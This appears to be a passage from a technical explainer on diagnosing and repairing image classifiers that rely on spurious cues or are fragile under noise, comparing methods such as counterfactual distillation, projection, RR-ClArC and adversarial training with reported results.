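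Sohail and colleagues ran the guided search 30 times and tested the saved patterns in a simulator. In the median run, 70 percent of the patterns made the robot leave the track. The figure was 53.85 percent for an unguided search, but that search also lacked the running archive of good patterns. The fairest comparison is with a search that kept the archive and the 51 images but placed circles at random, for which the figure was 57.5 percent. The maps therefore added about 12 percentage points, which is good evidence that they contain useful information about where noise does harm. The guided search took about 1.6 hours per run, compared with 1.3.

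The researchers also tried 60 patterns on the physical robot, half of which had caused a failure in simulation. They ran each pattern twice in the simulator and once on the robot, then compared each simulated run with the physical result. The physical robot failed in 58 of the 61 comparisons where the simulated robot failed, and in 28 of the 59 where the simulated robot stayed on the track. Failure in simulation was therefore a reliable warning, but success was weak evidence of safety. The physical track's tighter turns may explain part of the discrepancy.

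The method finds influential places, whether or not they are relevant. The tape is a core input, so a failure caused by noise there doesn't show that the network relies on irrelevant inputs. To test irrelevant inputs, an engineer could restrict the circles to areas outside the track. The black baseline would then matter more, because the search could completely miss a border that is black in all 51 images. Adding up plain squared gradients would avoid this problem.

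### Removing or balancing the cue in the data

Once an intervention test has confirmed that a network uses a source tag, the simplest repair is to delete the tagged photographs and retrain the network. Anders and colleagues point out that this also removes those pictures of horses from the training data, which is a problem when data are scarce.

The developer can balance the data without discarding any photographs. If a fifth of the horse pictures have the tag, the developer can paste it onto a fifth of the pictures in every other class. The tag then no longer helps predict the label, and further training reduces the network's reliance on it. The cat and dog experiment gives some reason to expect this to work, since networks trained with the watermark on half of each class did equally well with and without it.

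Pasting works for a tag or a logo but not for something like a person's gender. A developer who has enough real pictures that break the pattern has two common alternatives. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of pictures with and without the cue from each class. Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) trains on all the pictures but gives more weight to whichever group the network currently gets most wrong.

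Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds training pictures that break a spurious pattern. A generative model alters a photograph just enough to change the network's prediction, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the correct label has changed too. If the network uses a watermark to tell smiling from unsmiling faces, for example, the generative model may make the watermark bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher confirms that the person still isn't smiling, and the altered picture is added to the training data with its original label. This can work even when every original training picture follows the spurious pattern.

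### Penalties and edits inside the network

A developer can also leave the pictures alone and penalise attribution on a region that someone has marked as irrelevant. In a simple version, training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda \sum_{i \in M} g_i^2$$

where $M$ is the marked region, $g_i$ is the input gradient and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. By the variance formula for small noise, the sum is proportional to the noise that enters through the region, so the penalty should reduce that noise.

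Penalizing the gradient in a marked region may not stop the network from using a cue there. In the two-cue example, with score $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the gradient is zero on a photograph with both the horse and the watermark. If the developer marks the watermark only on photographs that have it, the penalty is zero and has no effect on training. Marking the same corner in every photograph helps, because the gradient there is 1 when neither cue is present. Anders and colleagues warn more generally that a penalty on the map doesn't guarantee that the network has changed how it uses its inputs, since people can alter a model's maps without changing its predictions.

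On Salient ImageNet, the researchers combined such a penalty with training noise, so the gain in core accuracy doesn't show how well the penalty works by itself.

Projection edits the network's internal representation of the cue. As in TCAV, the developer finds a direction $v$, here of length 1, that separates a layer's activations $a$ for pictures with and without the cue, using pictures of one class. A new step in the network then replaces every activation with

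$$h(a) = a - v\,\big(v \cdot (a - z)\big)$$

where $z$ is the average activation of pictures without the cue. Each picture now has the same value along $v$, so later layers can't tell from that direction whether the tag is there.

Projection works only as well as $v$ isolates the cue. If a core feature lies along a direction $u$, also of length 1, projection reduces its strength from 1 to $1 - (u \cdot v)^2$. When the angle between $u$ and $v$ is 60 degrees, $u \cdot v$ is 0.5 and the core feature loses a quarter of its strength. Projection also applies to every class, though a cue that is spurious for one class may be a core input for another.

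A related method, RR-ClArC, keeps the direction but adds a penalty on the slope of the class scores along it:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,(\nabla_a S \cdot v)^2$$

Here $S$ is a weighted sum of the class scores. The developer can set some of the weights to zero to limit the repair to the classes that need it.

### Which repairs work when data are scarce

Delzer and Bender compared five of these repairs under deliberately difficult conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation pictures. In the "two-sided" versions, 98 percent of each class followed the spurious pattern, while in the "one-sided" versions only one class was skewed and the other was evenly split. In each skewed class, only eight training and two validation pictures broke the pattern.

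In some cases, ordinary accuracy did not reveal the fault at all. One network that had to classify a small square as dark or bright got 97.5 percent of the validation pictures right, but it was mostly using the background. To expose this, the researchers measured accuracy separately for each class with each version of the background cue and averaged the four results. By this measure, the network scored 51.1 percent on test pictures.

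The table gives this average accuracy, in percent, for five of the nine datasets and for all nine. The cues were background brightness for the squares, watermark opacity for the smiles, the hospital's colour for the tissue, and size for the follicles, which the network had to sort by maturity.

| Repair | Squares, two-sided | Smiles, two-sided | Tissue, two-sided | Tissue, one-sided | Follicles | Average of nine |
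|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 51.3 | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 64.7 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 52.1 | 57.5 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 68.8 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 | 56.3 | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 71.3 |
| Projection | 78.6 | 65.9 | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 75.2 |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6 | 68.7 | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| Counterfactual distillation | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 84.1 |

Counterfactual distillation performed best on six of the nine datasets, but its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with scarce data wouldn't have. A human expert acting as the teacher would have had to judge about 4,000 altered pictures per dataset, four for each original. The method didn't improve average accuracy on the one-sided tissue pictures, and the researchers couldn't work out why. Both researchers had co-written earlier work on the method. They repaired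 only one network per dataset, so small differences in the table mean little.

Deep feature reweighting did badly because, in most cases, the network had memorised the method's 32 balanced pictures and already classified them all correctly, so there was almost no error left to learn from. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group. The method's inventors recommend using pictures that the network has never seen, which the comparison didn't allow.

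All the repairs except counterfactual distillation were also given the correct cue label for every picture. When the researchers used SpRAy to supply those labels instead, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. Projection still improved all five networks, but RR-ClArC lowered the follicle network's score from 72.5 to 68.8 percent.

Choosing between repaired networks was also hard because, with two validation pictures in a small group, one picture changes the average accuracy by 12.5 points. If a faulty network gets 20 percent of such pictures right, it will get both validation pictures right 4 percent of the time. A developer who tries 100 settings can therefore expect about four faulty networks to look repaired. RR-ClArC has many settings and was very sensitive to them, which probably explains much of its inconsistency.

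For a developer with few counterexamples and no expert, projection looks like the safest choice. It gave moderate gains on every dataset, and the final training took a minute or two. If an expert can judge the altered pictures, counterfactual distillation has more potential. Collecting even a hundred more real pictures that break the pattern may help more than either method, because the developer could use them both to repair the model and to test the repair.

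### Training with noise

Adding noise to the training pictures addresses the other fault. For a linear score $w \cdot x$ trained to match a target $y$, the average squared error over random noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w \cdot (x + \varepsilon))^2\big] = (y - w \cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The noise therefore acts like weight decay with a strength set by $\sigma$. If a border pixel is always black apart from the noise, each training step of size $\eta$ multiplies its weight by $1 - 2\eta\sigma^2$ on average. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, a leftover weight of 0.3 falls below 0.002 in 100 steps. The ordinary weight decay in the earlier example still left a weight of 0.015 after 60,000 steps.

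Adversarial training is an alternative to random noise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines it with a filter that blurs the feature maps after an early block of the network, mixes them, and adds the result to the originals. This is meant to reduce the fine fluctuations that make gradient maps speckled. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of convolutional networks on clean pictures and on pictures altered by an adversarial attack.

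| Dataset | Test pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | clean | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | attacked | 9.5 | 67.7 | 66.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | clean | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | attacked | 4.8 | 54.3 | 53.9 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | clean | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | attacked | 1.6 | 12.2 | 13.5 |

Adversarial training and smoothing together raised the concentration of the gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.51 to 0.54 on ImageNette, on a scale where 1 means that all the attribution falls on a single pixel. Smoothing also made the maps more stable under random noise. Adversarial training reduces another kind of stability, which takes the network's output into account, and smoothing only partly restored it.

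On ImageNette, then, the maps became slightly more concentrated and more stable, but clean accuracy fell by 30 points. That is a poor trade-off for someone worried about a noisy camera, especially as the study doesn't report accuracy under random noise. It measured how random noise changed the maps, and only on pictures that all three networks classified correctly.

### Checking for both faults after a repair

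A network trained with noise can still rely on a spurious cue if the cue is strong. Suppose that in horse photographs the animal gives an input of 1 and the source tag an input of 2, and that in car photographs both inputs have the opposite sign. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the weights that minimise the noisy training error are 0.19 for the animal and 0.38 for the tag. Under noise of that strength, the classifier mislabels about 4 tagged horses in a million, so it would do very well in a noise test on pictures that kept their usual tags. Under the same noise, it mislabels 19 percent of horses without the tag and nearly all horses with the car tag.

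A network can remain sensitive to noise after a cue is removed. A classifier that gives the tag no weight will correctly label a horse with a car tag, but it will mislabel 26 percent of horses under the same noise if it still has the hundred leftover border weights from the earlier example.

Published evaluations tend to check for only one of these faults. Delzer and Bender report whether repaired networks still depend on the cue, but not how they behave under noise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* tests resistance to attack but not reliance on spurious cues. A developer therefore has to repeat the insertion and removal tests on new pictures and run a separate noise test on pictures with and without the usual cue.

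The developer should also make and group new maps, because a network that can no longer use one cue may start relying on another. Delzer and Bender planted or studied one cue per dataset, but real datasets can have several. A new highlight is a reason to repeat the procedure. A map without one is much weaker evidence that the repair worked, particularly if the repair penalised the map itself. A developer who has trained a network to have small gradients in one corner will see a dark corner on its gradient map, but still has to paste the tag there to learn whether the network responds to it.
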